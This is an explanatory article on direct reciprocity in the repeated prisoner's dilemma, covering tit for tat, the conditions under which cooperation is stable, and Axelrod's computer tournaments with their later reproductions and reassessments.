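# Direct reciprocity: how conditional strategies sustain cooperation in repeated dilemmas

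## Repeated dilemmas and the idea of reciprocity

Direct reciprocity is cooperation between parties who meet repeatedly and base their treatment of each other on past treatment. Two neighbours who mind each other's children practise it if each would stop once the other did. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and to evolutionary biology, where it helps explain why animals make sacrifices for others that are not their relatives. The puzzle in both fields is why anyone helps when the helper gives something up, somebody else benefits, and often no contract or authority compels repayment.

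In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each party is tempted to defect, that is, to benefit from the others' cooperation without contributing. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for a party that cares only about its own results, an incentive that is missing when the parties face the dilemma only once.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, takes its name from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker devised for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers both the same bargain. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent,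 the prosecutor can convict them only of a firearms offence, and both serve a token sentence.

Two players each choose to cooperate (in the story, stay silent) or defect (confess) without knowing the other's choice. The game has four possible payoffs, which are numbers that express how good an outcome is for a player. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

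A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the other cooperates, defecting earns T, which is larger than the R earned by cooperating. If the other defects, defecting earns P, which is larger than the S earned by cooperating. A player can work this out without knowing anything about the other's payoffs or character. But two players who both reason this way earn P each, when they could have earned R each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could earn T by switching to defection.

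The dilemma can arise even between unselfish players, because payoffs can stand for any goal, including a generous one. For example, two famine charities that spend money on rival advertising may each feed fewer people than if both had held back, even though advertising was the right choice for each charity individually.

The donation game reduces the prisoner's dilemma to two numbers. Each player decides whether to pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b > c > 0. Paying is cooperation and keeping the money is defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, one player's payoffs are as follows.

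| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The player cooperates** | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| **The player defects** | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

A player's own move changes its payoff by only 1, whatever the other player does, while the other player's move changes it by 3. Each player's payoff therefore depends mostly on the other player, who has no reason to cooperate in a single round.

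Ordinary trade has this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill, who has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap but would prefer a blue one. Each can hand over a cap or keep it. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, swapping leaves each with 3 and keeping their caps leaves each with 1. Someone who keeps one cap and receives the other has 4, and someone who gives a cap away for nothing has 0. These payoffs are each 1 higher than those in the table, which doesn't change the reasoning.

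### Repeating the game

Suppose Bill and Rose will meet again. Each can now answer defection in one round with defection in the next, and cooperation with cooperation. Whether this helps sustain cooperation depends on how the series of meetings ends.

If both players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, the argument for defection comes back. Nothing follows round 100, so it is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and both defect. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens before it, nothing done in round 99 can be rewarded or punished later, so both defect there too. The same step applies to round 98, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It requires each player to be able to carry the argument through all 100 steps and to trust the other to do so.

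Most relationships have no fixed last meeting. Game theorists represent this with a continuation probability, δ, the chance that another round follows the present one. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, and the third with probability δ², so the expected number of rounds is 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1−δ). This is two rounds when δ = 0.5 and ten when δ = 0.9. Backward induction cannot start because no round is known in advance to be the last. After every round, the expected number of rounds still to come is the same, which is nine when δ = 0.9. The same mathematics covers a game that never ends but in which players value each round's payoffs δ times as much as those of the round before.

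In a single round only the order of the payoffs matters, but over many rounds players add their payoffs up, so the sizes matter too. Theorists usually require that R be larger than the average of T and S. Otherwise two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating. The donation game meets this requirement because taking turns yields an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 per round, compared with 2 for steady cooperation.

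A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that specifies the first move and the next move after every possible history of play. It may specify a probability of cooperating instead of a definite move. The number of possible strategies grows very fast with the number of rounds. In a two-round game, a player needs a first move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. These five choices give 2⁵ = 32 strategies that don't involve chance. A third round raises the number to 2²¹, more than two million. There are too many to compare one by one, so much of the theory works with a few simple rules.

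Three of these rules are basic:

- **Always cooperate** cooperates in every round.
- **Always defect** defects in every round.
- **Tit for tat** cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move.

The first two strategies are unconditional, since their moves don't depend on what the other player does. Tit for tat is conditional because its next move depends on earlier moves. The table shows how each strategy plays against someone who makes the moves in the top row, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

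| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The other player** | C | D | D | C | C | D |
| **Always cooperate** | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **Always defect** | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **Tit for tat** | C | C | D | D | C | C |

Tit for tat copies the other player's previous move, so it responds one round late. In round 2 it cooperates with a defector and earns S, and in round 4 it defects against a player who has just gone back to cooperating. Because it responds only to the last move, it resumes cooperating one round after the other player does. In the donation game, defecting against tit for tat still gains 1 immediately, but it risks losing a benefit of 3 in the next round, if there is one.

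### Where the idea came from

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American institute for research on military strategy. They wanted to know whether real players would learn to reach the Nash equilibrium, so they persuaded two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, to play 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation earned one player 0.5 a round and the other 1, while mutual defection earned the first 0 and the second 0.5.

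Both players cooperated in most of the 100 rounds. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, the player with the lower payoffs cooperated 68 times and the other 78 times. Both wrote comments as they played. The disadvantaged player defected from time to time because he resented earning less, and his partner, who called him "the stinker" after one of these defections, punished him by defecting on the following move. Yet cooperation brought each of them the same gain over mutual defection, 0.5 a round, so they were quarrelling over who earned more. From round 83 to round 98 both cooperated every time. They had seen the logic of the last round but acted on it only at the end, when the disadvantaged player defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100.

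One pair of colleagues with unequal payoffs cannot show how people in general behave. But Howard Raiffa, who became interested in the same game at about the same time, reported informal experiments in which players also failed to follow backward induction, whether or not they had been tutored.

The result's implications for the theory were open to dispute. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) reported six experiments and analyses and suggested ways to modify game theory to fit actual behaviour better. John Nash, whose equilibrium the game was meant to test, had commented on a draft of the original RAND report. He thought that the players had played one long game with many moves rather than 100 separate prisoner's dilemmas, so their conduct did not show how they should play a single round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits his brief comments with several ideas that later became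 standard. Nash distinguished games of known length from games that might always continue, and he treated a fixed chance of ending as equivalent to a rate of interest on payoffs. He also described a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever, which forms an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. He doubted that people could reason backwards through 100 rounds.

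Biologists came to reciprocity while trying to explain why natural selection, which favours traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce, would favour costly help to others. William Hamilton had shown in 1964 how selection could favour help between relatives. Robert Trivers, in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), explained how it could also favour help between individuals that are not closely related. An animal that gives another a large benefit at a small cost to itself can benefit overall if the other later returns the help. The cost and benefit are the c and b of the donation game, with the two acts of help happening at different times. This works only if the same individuals keep meeting and helpers can detect cheats and refuse to help them. Trivers thought that several human emotions help sustain reciprocity, including gratitude, anger at cheats, and the guilt that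 leads a cheat to make amends.

The two lines of work met when the political scientist Robert Axelrod and Hamilton wrote *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). They treated a strategy as a rule that sets the probability of cooperating based on the history of the interaction, and they asked which rules natural selection would preserve. If the number of meetings was known, the only such rule was to always defect. They therefore assumed a fixed probability that the same two individuals would meet again (their w, the δ used above) and tied it to biological facts such as average lifespan and mobility. Long-lived animals that stay in one place have a high δ. An evolutionary model of this kind does not require players who can calculate, because selection replaces the reasoning in Nash's version. Tit for tat was by then well known from Axelrod's computer tournaments, to which the psychologist Anatol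 Rapoport had submitted it.

### Other routes to cooperation

Help between relatives can evolve without reciprocity. According to Hamilton's explanation, as summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, selection favours helping when the cost is lower than the benefit multiplied by the relatedness of the two individuals. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8, so in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, selection would favour helping a sibling (3 × 1/2 > 1) but not a cousin (3 × 1/8 < 1). If a bird feeds its sister's chicks for this reason, the sister does not have to return the help, and the two do not have to meet again.

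In indirect reciprocity, repayment comes from third parties. For example, a shopkeeper may give credit to a stranger who has never done the shopkeeper a favour, because she has a reputation among other shopkeepers for paying her debts. Unlike direct reciprocity, this can work between people who meet only once, but it depends on news of past conduct reaching those who need it.

By-product benefits involve no sacrifice. A householder who lights her front steps to avoid falling also lights the pavement for passers-by. She would do this whether or not her neighbours lit theirs, because she benefits immediately. She faces no dilemma, since the action that helps others is also the best one for her.

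These explanations can be hard to separate. Neighbours may also be cousins, and helping a regular partner may improve the helper's reputation with onlookers. A good test is whether an animal helps another that has previously refused to help it. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe such an experiment by Krams and colleagues on flycatchers, small birds that will attack an owl near a nest. Pairs of birds could help either neighbours who had earlier helped them against an owl or neighbours who had not. Of 32 pairs, 30 attacked the owl near their former helpers, two stayed at their own nest, and none helped the neighbours who had refused. If the birds attacked simply because driving off an owl is good for every bird nearby, some of the 30 should have gone to the other nest.

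## Tit for tat against unconditional cooperators and defectors

A strategy's payoff depends on which other strategies its user meets. We again use the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with a continuation probability of δ = 0.9, so a pair plays ten rounds on average. With only three strategies, each player's expected payoff is easy to calculate for every pairing.

### Expected totals

Two players who cooperate in every round each earn 2 per round, or 20 in total. This happens whenever each player uses either unconditional cooperation or tit for tat, because neither strategy defects first.

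Over ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator, a permanent defector gains 3 per round and ends with 30, while the cooperator loses 1 per round and ends with −10. Against tit for tat, the defector gains 3 in the first round only. Both players defect from the second round on and earn 0, so the defector's total stays at 3 and tit for tat's at −1 however long the game lasts.

| Total earned by | against always cooperate | against always defect | against tit for tat |
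|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| **Always defect** | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| **Tit for tat** | 20 | −1 | 20 |

*The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) gives the same nine payoffs for any b, c and δ. When both players keep cooperating, each earns (b − c)/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1. A defector earns a total of b against tit for tat, whatever the value of δ. Longer relationships therefore make cooperation more valuable without making it more profitable to cheat a tit-for-tat player.

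Tit for tat loses to a defector only in the first round, so it loses 1 in total, while always cooperate loses 10. Among cooperators, its ability to retaliate brings no advantage, since it earns the same 20 as always cooperate. Because of this tie, unconditional cooperators can become common among tit-for-tat players, which then allows defectors to spread.

Tit for tat can never finish ahead of its opponent. It defects only in the round after its opponent does, so it never defects more often. If the opponent defected in the last round, tit for tat finishes behind by b + c = 4 points. Otherwise, the two scores are equal. Tit for tat can still do well because a player's success depends on its total score across all its games, not on how many opponents it outscores.

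If a third of a large population uses each strategy and players meet at random, tit for tat averages (20 − 1 + 20)/3 = 13 per game, always defect 11 and always cooperate 10. But if eight players in ten are unconditional cooperators and one in ten uses each of the other strategies, always defect averages 24.3 and tit for tat only 17.9. Defectors do best when there are many unconditional cooperators to exploit. Similarly, in a small computer tournament in the online textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity*, the permanent defector came first among five strategies, tit for tat third and the unconditional cooperator last.

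### When defection does not pay

If everyone else plays tit for tat, a player who always cooperates earns R in every round. Could another strategy earn more?

Tit for tat responds only to its opponent's last move, so the opponent is always in one of two situations. Tit for tat is about to either cooperate or defect. A move that is best in one of these situations is best whenever that situation returns, so the opponent needs to consider only three plans, which are to cooperate throughout, defect throughout, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. If neither permanent nor alternating defection earns more than cooperation against tit for tat, no strategy does. Axelrod makes this argument in *The Chronology of Cooperation*, a chapter of his 1984 book.

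A permanent defector earns T in the first round and P in every later one. Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A player who alternates earns T in the first round, when tit for tat is still cooperating. In the second round the player cooperates while tit for tat retaliates, and earns S. The third round is like the first. It is enough to compare one such pair of rounds with two rounds of cooperation, counting the second round of each pair at its probability δ. Cooperation is at least as good when

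R + δR ≥ T + δS,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

In the donation game T − R is c, while T − P and R − S are both b. The two conditions become the same one, δ ≥ c/b, which is 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. The reason is that a cooperative move against tit for tat always has the same value. It costs c now and brings b in the next round if there is one, whatever the players do in the other rounds. A player's expected total against tit for tat is therefore

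b + (δb − c) × (expected number of rounds in which the player cooperates).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a player facing tit for tat gets a total of 3, plus 1.7 for each round in which it cooperates, discounted to that round. Always defecting gets 3, alternating between defection and cooperation gets about 11, and always cooperating gets 20. If δb is smaller than c, each cooperative round reduces the total, so the best reply is never to cooperate.

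In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak gives the general rule that direct reciprocity can lead to the evolution of cooperation only if the probability of another encounter exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio of the helpful act. A modest chance of meeting again is therefore enough when the benefit is much larger than the cost, but another encounter must be almost certain when the two are nearly equal.

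Outside the donation game, the two conditions can differ. With Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, permanent defection against tit for tat stops being profitable at δ = 1/2, but alternating between defection and cooperation remains profitable until δ = 2/3. For values of δ in between, checking only permanent defection would miss a profitable way to exploit tit for tat. At δ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation earns 7.5, permanent defection 6.5 and alternation about 7.8. Each defection gains 2 immediately. Accepting the retaliation loses 3 in the next round, but that round takes place only 60% of the time, so the expected loss is 1.8.

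When both conditions hold, a population of tit-for-tat players is what Axelrod called collectively stable, meaning that no newcomer with a different strategy can earn more than the players already there. In *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, Axelrod (1981) proved theorems on when this is true against all possible strategies. A newcomer can still earn the same amount, so the result does not keep out players who always cooperate. It also assumes that nobody defects by mistake.

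Tit for tat needs retaliation to sustain cooperation. Unconditional cooperators cannot deter a defector at any value of δ, because the defector earns T in every round while the others earn R. A strategy that is never first to defect has a smaller version of this weakness if there is even one defection it has no chance of answering later. *The Chronology of Cooperation* points out that a newcomer could defect in just that round and cooperate in all the others.

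### How many tit-for-tat players are needed

These conditions explain how cooperation can last once tit for tat is common, but not how it could begin. In a population where everyone else always defects, a single tit-for-tat player earns −1 from each game, while the defectors earn 0 from each other. No other newcomer would do better than the defectors, since any cooperative move lowers its payoff and nobody reciprocates. Always defect is therefore collectively stable too, and unlike tit for tat, it is stable for every value of δ.

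The balance changes once there are enough tit-for-tat players for them to meet each other. Let z be their share of a large population in which everyone else always defects, and suppose that players meet at random. A tit-for-tat player then expects 20z − (1 − z) per game and a defector expects 3z. Tit for tat earns more if

20z − (1 − z) > 3z,

that is, if z > 1/18, or about 5.6%. Against a tit-for-tat player, using tit for tat instead of defecting gains 17 points (20 instead of 3). Against a defector it loses 1. One useful meeting therefore pays for 17 bad ones.

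For any b, c and δ, the threshold is

z = c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)).

Brandt and Sigmund derive this share and model how the population changes when more successful strategies become more common. Above the threshold, tit for tat earns more than defection and spreads, so its users meet each other more often, until the defectors are gone. Below it, defectors earn more and spread until tit for tat dies out. When a tenth of the population plays tit for tat, its users average 1.1 per game and defectors average 0.3. When 3% play it, they average about −0.4 and defectors about 0.1. Two populations with the same payoffs and the same δ can end up in opposite states because one started with slightly more tit-for-tat players.

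### Starting from a small cluster

A new behaviour is likely to begin with only one or two individuals, far fewer than even a threshold as low as 5.6% usually requires. Axelrod and Hamilton argued in 1981 that these newcomers need not meet others at random. Animals that stay near where they were born meet their neighbours more often than they meet the rest of their species, and people deal mostly with those in their own town or trade. A few tit-for-tat players can therefore have a good part of their meetings with one another, even when they are a negligible share of the population.

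Let p be the share of a tit-for-tat player's games that are with other members of its cluster. The defectors outside are so numerous that they almost never meet the newcomers, and they earn 0. A member of the cluster earns 20p − (1 − p), which is more than 0 if p > 1/21, or about 4.8%. In general the cluster needs

p > c(1 − δ)/(b − cδ).

The 4.8% is slightly less than the 5.6% needed under random mixing, because here the defectors hardly ever exploit a tit-for-tat player. More importantly, the 5.6% is a share of the whole population, while the 4.8% is a share of the newcomers' own meetings, which a handful of players can reach if they stay close together.

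*The Chronology of Cooperation* works through the same case using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat players earn 30 from each other and 9 from defectors, who earn 10 among themselves, and the required share is again 1/21 because R − P is 2 and P − S is 1 in both games. Axelrod imagines a business school teacher who teaches students to begin by cooperating in the firms they join and to return other firms' cooperation. This does better than defecting if the students stay close enough together that at least one in twenty of a firm's dealings is with another such firm. For games with a median length of 200 rounds, he puts the required share at one meeting in a thousand. That is a little too low, since his own method gives about one in 580, but a small share is still enough.

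Players who always cooperate would need a much tighter cluster. They earn 20 from each other but lose 10 to every defector, so they need p > 1/3, and longer games do not help because the gains and losses grow in proportion. In general they need p > c/b, which has the same form as Hamilton's condition for helping relatives, with the share of meetings inside the cluster in place of relatedness. Tit for tat can invade with a smaller p because it keeps cooperating with its own kind but stops after one round with a defector. Any newcomer that starts cooperation must risk cooperating before the other player has, and tit for tat takes that loss only once per defector. Axelrod proves that no strategy can invade a population of defectors with a smaller p than tit for tat needs.

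Defectors cannot use the same method to return. A cluster of defectors among tit-for-tat players would earn 3 from each game with the established players and 0 from each game with one another, while the established players earn 20. Defectors would therefore earn less the more they kept together. Axelrod shows that any strategy that is never first to defect can keep out clusters of any size if it can keep out newcomers who arrive singly. Among these strategies, this asymmetry favours cooperation, but the proof covers only newcomers that must earn more to get in, not those that earn the same and spread by chance.

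### When players are unlikely to meet again

All of this depends on δ. The table keeps b = 3 and c = 1 and changes only the chance of another round.

| δ | Expected rounds | Tit for tat earns from tit for tat | Always defect earns from tit for tat | Share of the population needed | Share of meetings needed in a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 5.6% | 4.8% |
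| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 50% | 20% |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 | none is enough | 29% |

At δ = c/b = 1/3, tit for tat no longer deters defection. A defector earns exactly as much from a tit-for-tat player as another tit-for-tat player does, so the share of tit-for-tat players needed for the strategy to do better than defection reaches 100%. At δ = 0.2 the formula gives 200%, which is impossible. Even if everyone else played tit for tat, a player would earn 3 by defecting, compared with an expected 2.5 by cooperating.

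In the last column, where δ = 0.2, a cluster whose members have 29% of their meetings with each other can still earn more than the defectors around it. This advantage comes mostly from cooperators meeting each other; reciprocity contributes little, since most games end before anyone can retaliate. The advantage is also fragile, because a defector who got into the cluster and met its members as often as they met each other would earn more than they did and could spread at their expense.

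Players' decisions depend on how likely they think another meeting is, and this estimate can fall suddenly. *The Chronology of Cooperation* quotes an account of how even a manufacturer's best customers stop paying when it begins to fail, claiming that the goods were defective or arrived late. They had paid before because they expected to need the supplier again. Axelrod suggests that members of Congress who look likely to lose the next election have similar trouble doing business with colleagues on the usual terms of trust. These are illustrations, not tests of the theory, and a failing firm may also have less money to pursue its debts. But they fit the formula, in which a lower chance of meeting again can end cooperation even if its cost and benefit stay the same.

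## What Axelrod's tournaments showed

The comparison of three strategies does not show how tit for tat would do against opponents designed to outplay it. Around 1980 Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit for tat won both of his tournaments, and many writers have since recommended it as the best way to play, though later work supports that recommendation much less well than it supports the victories.

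### The first tournament

Most of the 14 entries came from researchers who had published on game theory. The tournament was a round robin in which each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated or defected at random. Every match lasted 200 rounds, with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 (Axelrod 1984, *The Evolution of Cooperation*). Two programs that always cooperated with each other therefore scored 600 points each, and two that always defected scored 200 each. The program with the highest average score over all its matches won.

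Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest program and came first with an average of 504 points. The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, except in some cases in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the other programs averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 against each other, so their order depended mainly on their matches with programs that were not nice.

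A program by Leslie Downing did much to decide that order. It estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after it cooperated and after it defected, then chose the move with the higher expected long-run score. It initially assumed that its opponent was unresponsive, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat's replies shifted the estimates in favour of cooperation, and tit for tat scored 597 against it. One other nice program scored 601 against Downing's, and the other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores (this Rapoport is not the one who entered tit for tat).

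Johann Joss entered a version of tit for tat that also defected one time in ten after its opponent had cooperated. In one match against tit for tat, such a defection in round 6 started alternating retaliations. A second one, in round 25, led to mutual defection for the rest of the match. Joss's program won by 241 points to 236, but steady cooperation would have given each side 600.

Several other strategies would have beaten tit for tat. Axelrod had sent the contestants a sample program showing how to prepare an entry. The program played tit for two tats, which defects only if the opponent defected in both of the previous two rounds, and it would have won if anyone had submitted it. Downing's program would also have won, by a large margin, if it had started with estimates that fit a responsive opponent.

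### The second tournament

The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, and the random program brought the field to 63. The contestants ranged from a ten-year-old computer hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Axelrod (1980) notes in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that they could all learn from the first tournament's results. This time they did not know how long a match would last, so nobody could plan a defection for the final round. Each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last (δ = 0.99654).

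Anatol Rapoport was the only person to enter tit for tat, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats in the second tournament, where it came only 24th. Some contestants had concluded from the first tournament that forgiving strategies did well, and others that exploiting those strategies might work. David Gladstein's program Tester, for example, defected in the first round. If its opponent retaliated, it returned to cooperation and played tit for tat from then on. Otherwise it soon began to defect in every other round. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it never retaliates against this pattern and averages 1.5 points a round while Tester averages 4. But Tester itself finished 46th, because other programs retaliated against its defections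 and lowered its score.

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to five properties. It is nice, meaning that it is never the first to defect. It is provocable, so it retaliates immediately and is unprofitable to exploit. It is forgiving and returns to cooperation as soon as its opponent does. It is not envious, meaning that it is not designed to earn more than its opponent. It is also simple enough for others to recognise and adjust to.

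He also tested whether the victory depended on the mix of entries. In six hypothetical tournaments that gave extra weight to different types of program, tit for tat came first five times and second once. He then simulated a series of tournaments in which programs became more or less common according to their scores. Tit for tat kept its lead for 1,000 generations. The one program in the top fifteen that was not nice grew more common for about 200 generations, then died out as the weaker programs it exploited disappeared. These tests show that tit for tat's win did not depend on one mix of programs, but they all used the same 63 programs.

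### The 2025 reproduction

The code of the first tournament is lost, but the programs entered in the second survive as Fortran code. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, made the minimal changes needed to run them on modern computers. Axelrod had drawn five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. His report lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds), but the average of 151 implies that the fifth was 156. Because many programs make some moves at random, Knight and colleagues ran the whole tournament 25,000 times.

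Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs and had the highest average score, 2.88 points a round. Otto Borufsen's program, third in the original tournament, won about 31% and averaged 2.86. Seven others shared the remaining wins. Axelrod's published result was therefore the most likely one. Danny Champion's program, the original runner-up, fell to 12th place after Knight and colleagues corrected a counter that did not reset between matches. It is unclear whether this error affected the original result.

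Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat but has extra rules for breaking out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent seems random or very uncooperative. These additions brought little advantage in a field where most opponents were cooperative.

On average, programs cooperated in 75% of rounds, and only those in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues point out that the contestants knew tit for tat had won before, and that many designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. A strategy that rewards cooperation and never exploits anyone does well among such opponents.

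The researchers also tested 209 strategies from a public software library that had not been in the original tournament. When they added one of these to the field, tit for tat still won 85% of the time. When they added two, three or four, it won between 61% and 75% of the time and was still the most frequent winner. When it lost, the winner was usually Borufsen's program rather than one of the added strategies.

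Mistakes mattered more. When each move had a 1% chance of being reversed, average cooperation fell to 65% and tit for tat lost its lead, since one accidental defection can set off a series of retaliations. Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit for tat. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original contestants, many of whom would probably have prepared for mistakes if the rules had included them.

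Tit for tat also lost when all 209 newcomers joined the original 63 in a field of 272, this time without mistakes. Trained strategies, which an algorithm had adjusted until they scored well, took eleven of the top fifteen places. The winner used a lookup table, a list of moves for different histories of play. Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017) describes an earlier tournament with 176 strategies, in which tit for tat never won in 50,000 repetitions.

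The trained strategies had an advantage, however, because their training had prepared them for opponents from the same library, as Glynatsi and Knight (2020) explain in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*. Their success shows that tit for tat can be beaten, but not that they would do equally well against unfamiliar opponents. Some strategies designed by people also did well in the field of 272. A variant of tit for tat came third, and two versions of Gradual came ninth and 14th. Gradual responds to repeated defections with longer and longer retaliation, then cooperates for two rounds to let the opponent return to cooperation.

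### Whether the winner is the best strategy

No strategy can be best in every environment, and Axelrod did not claim that tit for tat was. The most profitable first move is to defect against an unconditional cooperator but to cooperate against tit for tat in a long game. A player that does not yet know which of them it is facing therefore cannot choose a first move that is best against both.

The scoring rule also matters. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent, so it would have come last in the first tournament if Axelrod had counted wins instead of points. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues found that the program with the most wins, 12, came only 11th on points, and that the two rankings were essentially unrelated across all the programs. They note that most sports decide tournaments by wins. But counting wins would change the game being studied, because two players who cooperate throughout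 and two who defect throughout would both draw, even though the first pair scores three times as many points.

Their objection to the format is stronger. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for tat won only 11% of these two-stage tournaments, while two other nice programs won 30% and 25%. Both scored 600 to tit for tat's 595 when they met it, which is the result when a player cooperates with tit for tat for 198 rounds and defects in the last two. This small advantage could decide a final once the uncooperative programs had been eliminated. It depended on knowing when the match would end, so it does not apply to the second tournament.

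The rules on who may enter can matter even more. An anniversary tournament in 2004 had more than 220 entries and allowed contestants to submit several programs each. According to Glynatsi and Knight, a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise each other and worked together to raise one member's score. Three of them took the top three places, but a player without the help of other programs could not use this method.

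### Which of the five lessons survive

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports about 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies to reduce the influence of any one set of entrants. The tournaments varied in length, and some included mistakes. No strategy did well in all conditions. In the earlier version of the study, tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the table in fixed-length matches without mistakes.

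Axelrod's advice to be nice still holds in games that are long or free of mistakes. When matches had more than about a 10% chance of ending after each round, Glynatsi and Knight found that strategies that mostly defect took most of the top places. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that, with these payoffs, tit for tat can sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least 2/3, because that calculation assumes that everyone else plays tit for tat. In a mixed field, some opponents never reciprocate and others never retaliate, so defecting can score better even when δ is above 2/3.

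Retaliating against defection and being forgiving also remain good advice, though the right balance depends on the conditions. Glynatsi and colleagues recommend retaliating more readily in short matches and being more generous where mistakes occur.

They reversed the other two lessons, advising players to be a little envious and saying it is fine to be clever. The leading strategies in the field of 272 fit this advice. They cooperated with each other but appear to have gained points by exploiting weaker opponents, and most were far more complex than tit for tat. Part of Axelrod's case for simplicity was that other players could recognise tit for tat and learn that exploiting it did not help them. That advantage was unusually large in 1980, when contestants had read about tit for tat before writing their programs.

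Glynatsi and colleagues also added a new lesson, that a strategy should adapt to its environment. Across their tournaments, strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the field average. This was a tendency across many different fields, and Axelrod's tournament was an exception. In the 2025 reproduction, tit for tat came first while cooperating in 92% of rounds, compared with an average of 75%.

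## Which conditional strategies make cooperation the best reply

A strategy's tournament score depends on which other strategies enter, so another way to judge it is by its opponent's best reply. If the opponent can do no better than cooperate in every round, the strategy can sustain cooperation with anyone who wants a high score. Tit for tat meets this standard when δ is high enough. So do several other strategies, some with more believable threats. None of them sustains cooperation between rational players who both know which round will be the last.

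### A known last round

Suppose Bill and Rose play the donation game, again with b = 3 and c = 1, for exactly three rounds. Both are rational, meaning that each chooses whatever earns most given what they expect the other to do. Three rounds are enough to show what each must know about the other for backward induction to work:

1. Round 3 is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so both defect.
2. In round 2, Rose's only reason to cooperate would be to get Bill to cooperate in round 3. If she knows that he is rational, she knows that he will defect in round 3 anyway, so she defects. Bill reasons in the same way.
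3. In round 1, Rose's only reason to cooperate would be to get Bill to cooperate later. She can rule this out only if she knows that he will defect in round 2, and he will do that because he knows that she is rational. So she has to know that he knows it.

Each additional round adds a layer of knowledge about knowledge, so a game of 100 rounds needs 99 layers. Game theorists cover them all by assuming common knowledge, which means that both players know something, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The argument assumes common knowledge of both the game's length and the players' rationality.

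A shorter argument shows that no Nash equilibrium of such a game contains any cooperation. In the last round in which either player would cooperate, that player could instead defect, and keep defecting in every later round. This gains 1 immediately and loses nothing afterwards, because the later rounds were already worth 0 and a defector never earns less than 0. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a game of commonly known length as having a single inefficient equilibrium, like the one-shot game.

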